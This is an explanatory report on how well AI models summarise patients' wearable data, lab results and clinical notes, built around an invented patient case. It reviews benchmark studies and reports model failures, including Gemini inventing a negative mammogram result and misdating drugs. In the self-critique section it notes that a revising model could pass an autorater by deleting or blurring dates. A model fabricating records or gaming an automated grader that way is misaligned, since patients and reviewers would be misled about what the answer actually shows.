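Charts alone were far worse than text, and adding charts to text made little difference. *ViSTA* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gap between text and charts with a newer model on a different task, predicting acute kidney injury from intensive-care measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.738 from text and 0.728 from plots, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Charts may still help when a series is too long to read as numbers. On the heart traces in *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, all four models did better with plots, by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

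How much a model gains from writing code depends on the question. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini Ultra 1.0, now a very old model, on 4,000 numerical questions. The model got 22% right when the data was pasted in as a text table, 74% when it wrote code in one step, and 84% when it could plan, look at the result and try again. For looking up exact values, *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) reports 97.9% for a model that simply reads the data, so code could hardly improve the result.

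In the most recent test, *AskWearables* (November 2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill evaluated their own company's product, which sends each question to a fixed library of tested calculations. Nine models answered 100 questions about ten synthetic people with 45 days of data each. Reading the raw export, Claude Fable 5.2 got 98 right and GPT-6.2 Astra got 96. Gemini 4 Neon got 82 and reached the output limit before answering the other 18. Older and smaller models improved a lot with the library. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, went from 63 to 98.

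Questions about trends were the hardest for models reading raw data. The nine models correctly identified whether heart-rate variability had gone up, gone down or stayed flat over four weeks only 44% of the time, compared with 100% when they used the library. The library had an advantage because the reference answers matched its rule for what counts as a trend. A fixed library also limits the queries a model can run. On a sample of the questions from Merrill and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 45% with the library and 65% with the raw data.

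On this evidence, the best choice for a record as short as the patient's 90 daily values is probably to give the model the numbers and let it run code on them.

### Working the patient's heart rate

The 90-day mean of 66.7 beats per minute does not show the drop on day 61, and a trend line is little better. If every day were exactly at its period's mean, a straight line fitted to the 90 values would fall by 0.19 beats per minute each day, from about 75 to 58. A model given only that slope would report a gradual decline over three months, even though the heart rate was level for 60 days and then dropped abruptly.

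An alarm with fixed limits would miss the fall in her heart rate from 71 to 58, because both values lie inside the range of 50 to 90 that Shukla and colleagues used. By their rules she had no heart-rate event, so a summary that ignored the drop would not lose marks.

Comparing the patient's values with her own baseline works better. Kodathala and colleagues define a personal baseline as the median and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) over the previous 28 valid days. A value inside that middle half is "within usual", and one more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside it is "far" above or below. If the middle half of the patient's values before 30 August ran from 70 to 72, her heart rate of 58 on day 61 is 12 beats, or six interquartile ranges, under the lower edge, which makes it "far" below usual.

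But the baseline moves as new readings enter it. By day 69, eight of the previous 28 days, more than a quarter, are at the new, slower rate. The lower edge of the middle half has therefore dropped to about 58, and 58 now counts as "within usual" under the same rule. An alert on day 61 would have caught the change, but a summary written on day 90 with this rule would report an ordinary heart rate.

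A summary therefore needs a fixed reference period. Software can find where that period ends by trying each day as the boundary and keeping the split that leaves the least variation within the two parts. For this patient, it would pick day 61 and give a fall of 13 beats, or 18%. This works only if the software has the earlier data. When Lee and colleagues removed the older history from the input, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on questions that depend on a personal baseline fell from 75.9% to 39.8%. A patient who asks about "the last 30 days" could accidentally cause the same problem, because that period contains only the slow readings.

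The watch data supports a statement such as "Your resting heart rate averaged 71 from 1 July to 29 August and 58 from 30 August to 28 September." The likely reason, the metoprolol she started on 30 August, has to come from her notes.

### How accurate the measurements are

All of this assumes that the watch's numbers are right. Researchers test a watch by comparing it with a more accurate instrument. They report the average error and the limits of agreement, a range that should contain about 95% of the individual errors.

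VO2 max is the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise, and doctors treat it as a measure of fitness. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Pixel Watch 3 against a chest strap and a breath analyser on a treadmill. The same group tested Apple's watch in *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (2026). For sleep, *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) compared six devices with a sleep laboratory's recordings of brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone.

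| Measure | Device | People | Average error | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate during exercise (beats per minute) | Pixel Watch 3 | 33 | −2.4 | −24.4 to 19.7 |
| VO2 max (mL/kg/min) | Pixel Watch 3 | 26 | −0.5 | −12.6 to 11.5 |
| VO2 max (mL/kg/min) | Apple Watch Series 10 | 35 | −6.3 | −18.2 to 5.7 |
| Total sleep (minutes) | Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 | +19.6 | −38 to 78 |
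| Total sleep (minutes) | Withings Scanwatch | 41 | +39.9 | −93 to 172 |
| Time awake after falling asleep (minutes) | Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 25 | −38.3 | −92 to 15 |

Heart rate is the most trustworthy of these. The limits look wide mainly because of two people whose readings were off by up to 61 beats, and without them the range narrows to −12 to 8. Measurement at rest should be easier than on a treadmill. Khushhal, Mohamed and Elsayed (2025), in *Accuracy of Apple Watch to Measure Cardiovascular Indices*, studied 260 heart patients and rated the watch's agreement with a heart-rate monitor as excellent, both at rest and in mild to moderate exercise. (The coefficient they print, 0.100, would mean almost no agreement and is presumably a misprint for 1.00.)

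Averaging also reduces random error. If each day's value had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 beats, the error in a 30-day mean would have a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √30, or about 0.9 beats. A constant error, such as always reading 2 beats low, cancels out when software subtracts one period's mean from the other's. Measurement error is therefore very unlikely to explain a fall of 13 beats on the same watch.

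Estimated VO2 max is far less reliable. Lambe and colleagues cite research linking each additional 3.5 mL/kg/min to an 11% lower risk of death, but the limits of agreement for both watches span about 24 mL/kg/min. The Apple Watch put 5 of 35 people in the right fitness band and was off by at least two bands for 18. The researchers didn't test whether repeated estimates track real changes over time, although such changes would be the most useful thing to report in a summary.

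This patient's VO2 max estimate may also be misleading. Watches estimate VO2 max from how the heart responds to exercise, and a slower heart rate usually means a fitter person. A drug that slows the heart could therefore raise her estimate while her fitness stays the same or gets worse. Both VO2 max studies excluded people on such drugs, so the size of the effect is unknown. If a summary had already misread her other data as a sign that she was getting fitter, citing a rising VO2 max as proof would add a second misreading.

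Wearables also measure sleep stages poorly. Schyvens and colleagues compared the six devices with laboratory measurements and found Cohen's kappa values between 0.21 and 0.53, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All of them recognised more than 90% of sleep but only 29% to 52% of wakefulness, because lying still while awake produces wrist-sensor readings much like those of sleep. The Garmin device recorded an average of 4 minutes awake, while the laboratory measured 42. A change of 20 minutes in one night's sleep isn't worth mentioning in a summary, though a large shift that lasts for weeks may be.

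Movement and skin pigmentation can both interfere with the optical sensor. Neither VO2 max study included anyone with the two darkest of the six standard skin types, so it is hard to say from these studies how much pigmentation matters on current watches. The participants were also mostly fit and young, with an average age of 29 in the Pixel study and 23 in the Apple study, and all of them were younger than the patient, who is 58.

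### Gaps in wear and changes of device

A watch counts no steps when it isn't worn, and a summary that ignores wear time will present the missing data as inactivity. The patient's recorded daily steps fell from 7,800 to 5,100. If she still took 7,800 steps a day, spread evenly over 15 waking hours, but wore the watch for only 10 of them, it would count 5,200. The unworn hours would then explain nearly all of the drop. Heart rate is less sensitive to wear time because it is reported as an average, not a total.

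Data can also go missing even when devices are charged and synced. Staff did both for every device in the sleep study, but some or all of the night's data was missing for 18 of 43 people wearing the Garmin and 15 of 35 wearing the Apple Watch.

Models used to be very bad at noticing gaps in data. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) scored analysis plans on whether they checked that enough data was available. Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 5.3% on its own and 66.5% inside an agent that had to write a detailed plan before any code. Newer models do better. Kodathala and colleagues included five questions that were unanswerable because days were missing or had never synced, and Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon answered "unknown" every time, even from raw data. Weaker models often gave an answer anyway. For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave 29,680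 steps as a week's total, although the library's output included a warning that it covered only four of the seven days.

Software can fill gaps in wearable data with estimates. SensorFM reconstructs missing stretches much more accurately than simpler methods, and Narayanswamy and colleagues report that this improves daily figures. The filled-in values are still guesses, so a summary shouldn't include them when counting days of data.

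Recording with two devices at once causes the opposite error. When one synthetic person's phone and watch both recorded the same walks, gpt-oss-120b added the two step counts and reported 11,405 steps instead of 7,409.

Replacing a device can create a false trend. The Apple Watch underestimated VO2 max by 6.3 on average and the Pixel Watch by 0.5, so someone who switched from the first to the second might see a gain of nearly 6 without becoming any fitter. This figure is rough because the two studies tested different people. A software update can have the same effect and is harder to notice because the watch looks the same. The published accuracy figures apply only to the software versions tested, which were watchOS 11 for the Apple Watch and Wear OS 5.1 for the Pixel Watch.

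### Checking a statement about wearable data

The first check is how many days of data each number is based on. Writing "58 on average, from 27 of 30 days" instead of "58 on average" lets the reader judge the number. Kodathala and colleagues expect 16 hours of heart-rate data and 12 hours of step data a day, exclude days with less than 60% of that from the baseline, and require at least 14 valid days to calculate one. Other cut-offs would be reasonable. For steps, the summary should also compare hours of wear in the two periods, since the drop in the patient's step count might disappear once software corrects for wear time.

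The device history comes next. It covers which watch the patient wore, which software version it ran, and the date of every change. If the patient had bought a new watch or installed an update on 29 August, her 13-beat drop would need to be checked, for example against a pulse taken by hand or at a clinic.

Ordinary code should then recompute every figure in the finished text from the daily values. This catches correct numbers with the wrong label, such as 66.7 presented as her September average. Already tested functions are better for this than new ones written by the model, because even the agent built by Heydari and colleagues passed only 75.5% of expert-written tests on its first attempt.

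Last, the summary should show a chart beside the sentence. A person can see at a glance whether a heart rate drifted down or dropped overnight, even though charts may be a poor input for models. The chart should leave missing days blank rather than draw a line across them, and it should mark any change of device. The range of the axis also affects how large a change looks. On a scale from 0 to 200, the fall in the patient's heart rate takes up less than 7% of the height and looks like noise, while on a scale from 50 to 80 it takes up 43%.

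## Reading clinical notes and keeping events in order

The patient's metoprolol prescription is in a clinician's note, and notes are harder to interpret than lab reports. A lab value usually has a unit and a date beside it, but a sentence in a note may describe the patient's health now, their health last year or their mother's health, and the reader often has to work out which.

### Why notes are hard to summarise

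A patient's clinical notes can be as long as a novel. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,945 US patient records with an average of 12,921 words of notes each, and the longest had 77,151 words. In Axios' *After a near-death experience, ChatGPT gave me closure my doctors didn't* (2026), the writer describes uploading all 820 pages of her own record.

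Much of the text in clinical notes is repeated. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier notes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, found that in one intensive care unit, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. The share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%, and the rest came from templates.

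Copied text becomes wrong when the patient's condition changes and nobody updates it. A reviewer on Grattan's team compared the copied passages in 173 notes with drug charts, orders and test reports, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes. Most were omissions, and 58 were temporal errors. One note still described an oxygen reading as improved and a heart drug as stopping, although the reading had since worsened and doctors had restarted the drug. Notes with more copied text tended to have more temporal errors, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The condition of patients in intensive care can change by the hour, so an ordinary clinic's notes probably contain fewer such errors.

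Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether repetition itself confuses a model. They padded 300 hospital records with extra text, up to half of the total, and had models summarise each hospital stay. Text copied from earlier human notes barely changed the summaries. The same amount of AI-written summary made them less accurate, by 0.47 points on a five-point scale when padding made up half the record. This effect is modest, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. One outdated drug would hardly change the score for a whole summary, so the experiment doesn't show that copied text is safe. It does suggest that outdated content is a bigger problem than the amount of text.

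Liu and colleagues also inserted possible diagnoses that were absent from the record, worded cautiously, as a doctor would list conditions to consider. These reappeared in 16% to 25% of the main model's summaries, depending on how closely the diagnosis fitted the patient's main illness, and were nearly always still presented as possibilities. A clinician reviewed a sample of 24 insertions and judged 14 truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in care.

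AI tools that draft notes may change this mix of errors. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied text in AI-assisted emergency notes, but the researchers did not check whether the notes were accurate.

Family history causes a different kind of confusion, because a relative's illness is often listed near the patient's own. In one of the short record summaries that Sayres and colleagues prepared, an 88-year-old woman's past conditions include "Stroke (Mother)". A model that dropped "(Mother)" would wrongly attribute the stroke to the patient. Another patient's "current medications" include a steroid injection, with a note that she is not taking it.

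Old drug lists persist partly because clinicians can bring them into each new note from elsewhere in the record, as *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* describes. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can't tell whether such a list is still accurate. That paper used GPT-4, which is now very old, but a newer model has the same difficulty if the list is its only evidence.

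### A test with 2,257 questions

There was little research on summarising whole records until recently. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues) covers 30 studies published up to June 2024. Seventeen dealt with radiology reports, and only one analysed risks to patient safety.

Sayres and colleagues at Google Research ran a much larger test on 2,257 consumer health questions, which they collected from web searches, chatbot templates and patients' phone calls to their care teams. A model matched the web questions with records they could plausibly belong to and filled in the chatbot templates from patients' records. The phone questions came from the patients' own records, which the researchers cut off at the date of the call.

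Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question at three levels of context:

- no record at all
- a basic record of about 270 words, with the patient's age, sex, race, diagnoses and current drugs
- the full notes, in date order

An autorater, a language model that grades answers against a rubric, scored all the answers. Clinicians also scored the answers to 95 of the questions. Both had the patient's full record while grading, so a generic answer could lose points for ignoring information that Gemini was never given. Scores run from −1 to 1. On the helpfulness scale, 0 means "moderately helpful" and 0.5 means "very helpful".

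| Measure | No record | Basic record | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, clinicians, 95 questions | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness, autorater, all questions | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Overall harm, clinicians, 95 questions (higher is safer) | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The gain in helpfulness is large and statistically significant for both clinicians and the autorater, though the autorater gave much higher scores. Clinicians also found the answers easier to act on, with scores rising from 0.61 to about 0.85.

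Ratings of overall harm did not differ significantly, but 95 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect of access to records on safety, in either direction. One component, the likelihood of harm, improved with full notes, narrowly passing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.034).

The comparison is flawed because Gemini received detailed instructions on how to answer only when it also received a record. Sayres and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions by giving similar ones without a record. The autorater's helpfulness score rose only from 0.18 to 0.26, so the records account for most of the gain.

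For these questions, clinicians saw no significant benefit from the full notes, which ran to thousands of words, over the basic record of 270 well-chosen words.

### Four groups of failure

Sayres and colleagues also had the autorater check how each answer used the record, and sorted the faults it found into four groups. The rates below come from the autorater, not clinicians.

Errors about the timing of events were the most common. On 16 November, a patient asked about a culture taken the previous Saturday. Gemini correctly replied that the result was missing, but it attributed the culture to an abscess and an antibiotic from August, as if that treatment were still going on. In another case, a hospital had changed a patient's blood pressure drugs in May. Records from June and July showed that she was back on her earlier drugs, yet the answer on 20 July presented the hospital's drugs as current.

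The autorater flagged temporal errors in 69 answers with the basic record (reported as 2.79%) and in 162 with full notes (reported as 5.74%). These percentages don't match the total of 2,257 questions, which would give 3.1% and 7.2%. Either way, the rate at least doubled with full notes.

Some of these errors may come from the data. The records use fake names and dates to protect privacy, and one patient appears under at least six names. If the dates are equally inconsistent, some timelines could be impossible to follow. One pregnant patient's record gives 10 weeks and 6 days on 1 January and, apparently, 8 weeks and 6 days on 24 January. By 11 February she would have been nearly 17 weeks pregnant by the first entry and just over 11 by the second. Gemini gave her a figure of 18 to 19 weeks, which matches neither entry, and did not mention the contradiction.

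Poor grounding, which includes fabrication, means that the record doesn't support what the answer says about the patient. For example, a woman asked for her mammogram results when Gemini had only her basic record, which contained none. Gemini reported a negative screening mammogram on 21 December 2018 and a ten-year breast cancer risk of 2.1%, below average for her age. With the full notes, it found that her mammogram was overdue and that her sister had developed breast cancer at 43. The invented result could have led her to skip a test she needed.

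Other grounding errors distorted real data. In one, Gemini correctly read a prescription for two 150 mg tablets twice a day but gave the daily total as 1,200 mg instead of 600 mg. In another, it changed the date of an ultrasound finding from 19 June 2023 to June 2019, possibly by reading the day as a year.

In the third group, Gemini did not flag faulty or missing data. For example, it accepted physically impossible changes in height and weight, and it gave recommendations without mentioning that an allergy history was missing. The clinicians found a similar lapse in an answer about possible bronchitis. Gemini correctly listed the patient's past blood clots and her combined contraceptive pill as risk factors, but did not mention that someone with that history should probably not be on that pill.

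In the last group, the model ignored context. One patient had found physical therapy helpful but stopped because it "got expensive", and switched to home exercises. Gemini recommended physical therapy as the main next step without mentioning the cost. Relying too heavily on the record can be just as bad. When a patient asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini considered only causes already in the record, and clinicians rated the answer potentially harmful.

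### Why more notes brought more temporal errors

The basic record has a single list of current drugs, so much of the sorting is already done. The full records cover an average of about 40 encounters per patient, and many of the notes from those encounters may include their own drug list. Each list was presumably right at some point. To identify the patient's current drugs, a model has to find the latest reliable entry among the older ones.

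Gemini made these errors even though its prompt stated that the notes were in chronological order and that the question was about the present. Including this information in the prompt therefore isn't enough to prevent them.

Answers based on full notes can also contain more errors because they include more details about the patient. An answer that mentions six past events could misplace any of them in time, whereas generic advice about sinus medicine contains no patient dates. Sayres and colleagues did not separate this effect from confusion caused by old entries. A study could do so by keeping the length of the notes fixed and varying how many outdated drugs and results they contain.

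Records with more notes also contain more contradictions. On the phone-call questions, the share of answers that missed a conflict in the data rose from 1.3% with the basic record to 3.2% with full notes.

Sometimes the full notes prevent an error. The 88-year-old woman asked why her blood pressure was so low. Her basic record showed only that she had started blood pressure medication in March, so Gemini suggested that a pill might be lowering it too much. The full notes showed that her doctor had stopped the pill in July for that reason, and the answer based on those notes took this into account.

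### Does self-critique fix the errors?

Sayres and colleagues then tried to repair the answers automatically. The autorater checked each answer, a second model revised any answer with a fault, and the autorater graded the new version. The table shows the number of faults in answers based on full notes.

| Fault | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal error | 162 | 4 | 98% |
| Missed conflict in the data | 66 | 10 | 85% |
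| Poor grounding | 57 | 23 | 60% |
| Missed gap in the data | 23 | 6 | 74% |

The paper's discussion reports an 89% reduction in grounding problems, which does not match the fall from 57 to 23. The higher figure may come from a different set of answers. Based on the table, poor grounding was the largest remaining problem.

The 98% is hard to trust because the same autorater found the faults and judged the repairs. Any error it missed the first time is counted neither as a fault nor as a repair. The second model could also pass the autorater's check by deleting a date or making it vague, which removes the fault but may leave the patient with less information.

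Random grading mistakes would also make the repair look more effective than it was. Suppose 60 of the 162 temporal flags were false alarms, and the autorater would repeat such a mistake only 5% of the time. A second grading would then clear 57 of the 60 even if the text had not changed.

A fairer test would send the unrevised answers through the autorater again as a control, then have clinicians compare the old and new versions without knowing which was which. Sayres and colleagues wanted to know whether an automated process could find and resolve these faults, and did not present the loop as a finished safeguard. The results are encouraging on that narrower question, but they are much weaker evidence that a patient would see 98% fewer temporal errors.

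The study's task also differed from writing a multimodal health summary. Gemini answered single questions from text, and the researchers did not test PDFs, photos or wearable data. A summary of a whole record mentions more events than an answer to one question, so it may well be more likely to contain at least one temporal error. Gemini 3.0 Flash is no longer Google's latest model, and newer ones may do better.

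### The ibuprofen entry

The invented patient's two notes conflict about ibuprofen. A clinician stopped it in February 2026, but it is still on the drug list of 30 August. Software that always uses the newest note would wrongly list ibuprofen as a current drug.

The February entry is better evidence because it describes a decision, while the August entry is only a line on a copied list. Software can look for signs of copying. If the list has the same wording and order as one in an older note, it probably came from there. If it leaves out metoprolol, which the clinician started at that visit, nobody had updated it.

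The software at the hospital that Grattan and colleagues studied stores the origin of every character in a note, so their reviewer could highlight the copied text. A note that reaches a chatbot as plain text has probably lost that information.

Even so, the February note doesn't prove she has stayed off ibuprofen. People can buy it without a prescription, so she could have started again without a clinician recording it. A good summary would read: "A clinician stopped your ibuprofen in February 2026. It is still on the drug list in your 30 August note, but that list may be out of date. Are you taking it now?" Her answer matters because ibuprofen can cause bleeding and her September blood test shows anaemia.

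### Building a dated list of drugs and diagnoses

This mistake is less likely if the software first builds a dated list and then writes the summary from it. A language model can pull the statements out of the notes, and ordinary code can sort them by date and calculate daily doses.

1. **Put the notes in order of the visit.** The date on which a clinician signed a note should go in a separate field. *From Sentiment to Signal* warns that text available to an algorithm at 16:00 may describe an assessment made at 09:00, and in an intensive care unit seven hours can matter.

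2. **Mark repeated text.** A repeated sentence should keep a link to the note where it first appeared, so that an old statement doesn't gain a new date each time someone copies it. *CARE* (2026) treats two sentences as near-duplicates if the words they share make up at least 80% of all the different words in the pair. By this rule, 19.9% of sentences repeated something from earlier in the same hospital stay. The rule is too loose for drugs, though. Two sentences of ten different words each, identical except that one has "continue" and the other "stop", share 9 of 11 words, or 82%. Software should therefore accept only exact repeats in sentences about drugs.

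3. **Make one row for each statement.** The row needs the drug or diagnosis, the person it concerns, what happened, the date, the source note and the exact words. For a drug, "started", "stopped", "dose changed" and "on a list" are different events. For a diagnosis, the row should distinguish confirmed, possible, ruled out and past. The field for the person keeps a mother's stroke out of her daughter's history.

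4. **Work out the current status.** A recorded decision to start or stop a drug usually counts for more than a later list, but this can't be a fixed rule. In the case of the hospital that changed a patient's blood pressure drugs in May, it was the later outpatient records that were right. If those had been plain drug lists, a rule that always prefers decisions would have repeated Gemini's mistake. When a later list contradicts an earlier decision, the software should mark the status as unclear.

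5. **Settle unclear entries with another source.** Grattan and colleagues checked notes against signed orders and the chart of drugs that nurses had actually given. Outside hospital, pharmacy records can show whether a patient collected a prescription. For anything she can buy herself, someone has to ask her.

For the invented patient, the list would look like this:

| Item | Status | Evidence and source | To check |
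|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | Unclear, probably stopped | Stopped: February 2026 note. On a copied list: 30 August 2026 note | Is she taking it now? |
| Metoprolol, 25 mg twice daily | Started 30 August 2026 | 30 August 2026 note | Is she still taking it, and at this dose? |
| Palpitations | Symptom, cause not recorded | 30 August 2026 note | Has anyone found a cause? |
| Anaemia | No diagnosis in the notes | September 2026 lab report, after the last note | Has a clinician seen the result? |

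The last two rows keep the list from overstating what the records show. Palpitations are a symptom, and listing them as a diagnosis would suggest that someone had explained them. The lab report clearly shows anaemia, but the latest note is older than the blood test, so "No diagnosis in the notes" doesn't mean that a doctor looked at the result and was not concerned.

The software should still have access to the original notes when it writes the summary and answers questions. The similar helpfulness scores for the basic record and the full notes suggest that a short list is enough for many questions, but Gemini invented the mammogram result when it had only the basic record. If the patient asks why her clinician stopped ibuprofen, the software should check the February note and tell her if the reason isn't there.

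## Linking findings across sources

The patient started metoprolol on 30 August, according to the dated list, and their resting heart rate dropped the same day. A summary that reports both facts without connecting them has a missing link. A false link is an incorrect connection between two true facts, such as when a summary attributes the slower heart rate to better fitness.

Reducing missed links between findings can increase wrong ones, and vice versa. For example, a model instructed to connect as much as possible will probably miss fewer links, but it will also have more chances to make a wrong one.

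### What slowed her heart

Metoprolol is a beta blocker, which means it blocks the effect of adrenaline on the heart. It starts to work within hours, and a fall in heart rate of 13 beats per minute is an ordinary response. The drug would therefore produce the pattern the watch recorded, a sudden drop on day 61 that lasts while she keeps taking the tablets.

Exercise also lowers resting heart rate, but usually by only a few beats and over weeks or months. If she were getting fitter, her heart rate should have fallen gradually, and she would probably have been more active. But it was level for 60 days, and her recorded steps fell by 35%. A new watch could also cause a sudden drop, so her device history is worth checking even for a link this strong.

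Metoprolol also changes how to interpret her heart rate from then on. Anaemia and blood loss normally make the heart beat faster, but metoprolol, a beta blocker, blunts that response. A resting heart rate of 58 is therefore poor evidence that her anaemia is mild or stable.

### Whether to believe the HbA1c

Sugar attaches to haemoglobin throughout a red blood cell's life of about four months, so older cells carry more of it. In iron deficiency the body makes fewer new cells, so the cells in circulation are older on average and HbA1c can rise even if blood sugar hasn't. Studies generally find this effect, but its size varies. Recent bleeding has the opposite effect because the replacement cells are young. A woman who is iron deficient because she is bleeding could have both distortions at once.

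Her glucose results offer a rough check. A standard formula converts HbA1c into average glucose:

Average glucose in mg/dL = 28.7 × HbA1c in % − 46.7

An HbA1c of 6.4% corresponds to an average glucose of about 137 mg/dL, well above the 104 mg/dL that the laboratory measured in September. The HbA1c could be falsely high, or it could be correct if she gave the glucose sample before breakfast, since the average includes the hours after meals. The record doesn't state whether she had fasted, so the link between her iron and her HbA1c is possible but unconfirmed. A fasting glucose test would help now, and a new HbA1c would be easier to interpret once her iron has recovered.

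### Palpitations, steps and the missing iron

Anaemic blood carries less oxygen, so the heart pumps harder and faster. Some people feel this as palpitations, and many tire easily. Anaemia could therefore explain both the symptom in the August note and the fall in steps.

The blood test came after the palpitations, but iron stores usually take months to run down, so she was probably already anaemic on 30 August. The palpitations could still have another cause, such as an abnormal heart rhythm or an overactive thyroid, and the record has no heart trace or thyroid test.

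The drop in steps has even more possible explanations. Metoprolol makes some people tired, and hours when she wasn't wearing the device could account for nearly all of the drop. Weekly step counts would help separate these explanations, because a drug she started on 30 August can't have caused a decline that began in July.

Her ferritin of 6 means she is almost certainly iron deficient. At 58 she has probably been through menopause, so periods are an unlikely cause and the main worry is slow bleeding from the gut. British and American gastroenterology guidelines recommend a camera examination of both the stomach and the large bowel when a postmenopausal woman has iron deficiency anaemia without an obvious explanation. Ulcers, polyps and cancer can all bleed too slowly to notice. Coeliac disease can also cause iron deficiency by reducing absorption, and a blood test can screen for it.

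Ibuprofen is a weak explanation for the fall in her haemoglobin if she has stayed off it. Her haemoglobin was normal in January, and the fall came later, probably mostly after her clinician stopped the drug in February. If she has gone back to ibuprofen, it is a stronger explanation, but she could still have a tumour as well. The drug is easy to blame wrongly because it is in her record and can cause gut bleeding. This mistake could do more harm than the false link about fitness, because a patient who thinks she knows the cause may put off the examination.

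The table separates what medicine has established in general from what this record supports.

| Possible link | In general | In this patient | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol slowed her heart | Established | Very likely | Her device history and a pulse taken by hand |
| Better fitness slowed her heart | Established, but gradual | Very unlikely | Activity and heart rate before 30 August |
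| Iron deficiency raised her HbA1c | Established, but the size varies | Possible | Fasting glucose now, HbA1c again after treatment |
| Anaemia caused her palpitations | Established | Possible | A heart trace, a thyroid test, and whether treating the anaemia stops them |
| Anaemia reduced her steps | Established | Possible | Weekly steps, corrected for wear time |
| Gut bleeding caused her iron deficiency | Established | Possible, and needs investigation | Camera examination of the stomach and bowel |
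| Ibuprofen caused the bleeding | Established | Possible, but weak if she stayed off it | Her own account and the camera examination |

Most of these links are well established in general, but only one is very likely in this patient. A model that has learned a lot of medicine can easily mistake a well-established link for a likely explanation in a particular patient.

### Google's test with clinicians

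Heydari and colleagues asked clinicians whether health summaries connect different kinds of data. They compared a health agent built on Google's Gemini 2.0 models with Gemini 2.0 Pro on its own. The agent could search the web and the medical literature, look up population statistics and run Python. It worked in a cycle of breaking a request into steps, looking something up, examining the result and deciding what to do next.

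The data came from 1,165 people who shared Fitbit records, answered questionnaires and gave blood samples at a commercial laboratory. Working with clinicians, the researchers identified the ten most common health profiles and chose 30 participants, three for each profile. Both systems answered the request "Can you summarize my health data?" for every participant.

Five physicians then rated the two summaries side by side without being told which system had written which. They spent 77 hours on 300 sets of ratings, or about 15 minutes per summary. The table gives the percentage of "yes" ratings for each of the seven yes-or-no questions.

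| Question, in short | Gemini 2.0 Pro (%) | Health agent (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the suggested next steps justified? | 86.0 | 87.3 | 0.707 |
| Is everything accurate and consistent with the source data? | 75.0 | 72.7 | 0.567 |
| Do the diagnoses match the source data? | 93.3 | 92.1 | 0.661 |
| Does it highlight the most important findings and risks? | 73.8 | 96.4 | below 0.001 |
| Does it connect and interpret different data sources? | 50.0 | 79.4 | below 0.001 |
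| Is it comprehensive and clear? | 64.2 | 96.4 | below 0.001 |
| Are its references relevant and accessible? | 42.7 | 77.6 | below 0.001 |

The clinicians also judged how useful each summary would be before an appointment. They gave one of the top two scores to about 65% of the agent's summaries and 30% of Gemini's. When they had to choose, they preferred the agent's summary 93.3% of the time for comprehensiveness and 82.4% of the time for trustworthiness.

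The agent was much better than plain Gemini at linking findings across data sources. Clinicians saw no real connection between sources in half of their ratings of Gemini, compared with about a fifth for the agent. But the reported margins for this question are wide, at ±15.0 points for Gemini and ±16.9 for the agent, while the agent's margin for highlighting important findings is only ±0.6. The clinicians agreed that the agent made more connections, but they probably had quite different ideas of what counts as one.

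The accuracy result is more worrying because in over a quarter of ratings, a clinician found something in the agent's summary that was wrong or inconsistent with the data. The agent was no more accurate than Gemini, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. In Google's announcement, Heydari and colleagues write that the agent "consistently outperforms the base model across all benchmarks". This fairly describes the main results, but not the results on the three questions closest to medical correctness. The announcement describes a research prototype, not a Google product.

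### Why the agent made more links

The agent's instructions are a likely reason it did better on four questions. Its prompt calls it "crucial" to try to connect data from different sources, such as wearables and blood tests. It also requires the agent to cover the most important concerns, define every medical term and list the web pages it used. These requirements match the four questions. Gemini's general prompt introduced it as a health expert and asked it to reason step by step, but included none of these requirements.

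Greater medical knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the 29-point rise in cross-modal links. Heydari and colleagues found that the agent scored 83.6% and Gemini 81.8% on 2,145 exam-style questions about hormones, the heart, sleep and fitness. That difference seems too small to explain the rise.

Running Gemini without tools but with the agent's full instructions would show how much the tools contributed. If most of the gain remained, a developer could link more findings with a longer prompt at almost no cost. The tools would still matter for references, since a model without search has to produce web addresses from memory.

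Two of the rubric's labels can also be misleading. Under "comprehensiveness", the clinicians judged mainly whether a college-level reader could follow the summary and whether it defined its terms. Under "trustworthiness", they were told to choose the response that felt "more personalized to the user and acknowledges your data". The 82.4% preference is therefore weak evidence that clinicians thought the agent's claims were more likely to be true.

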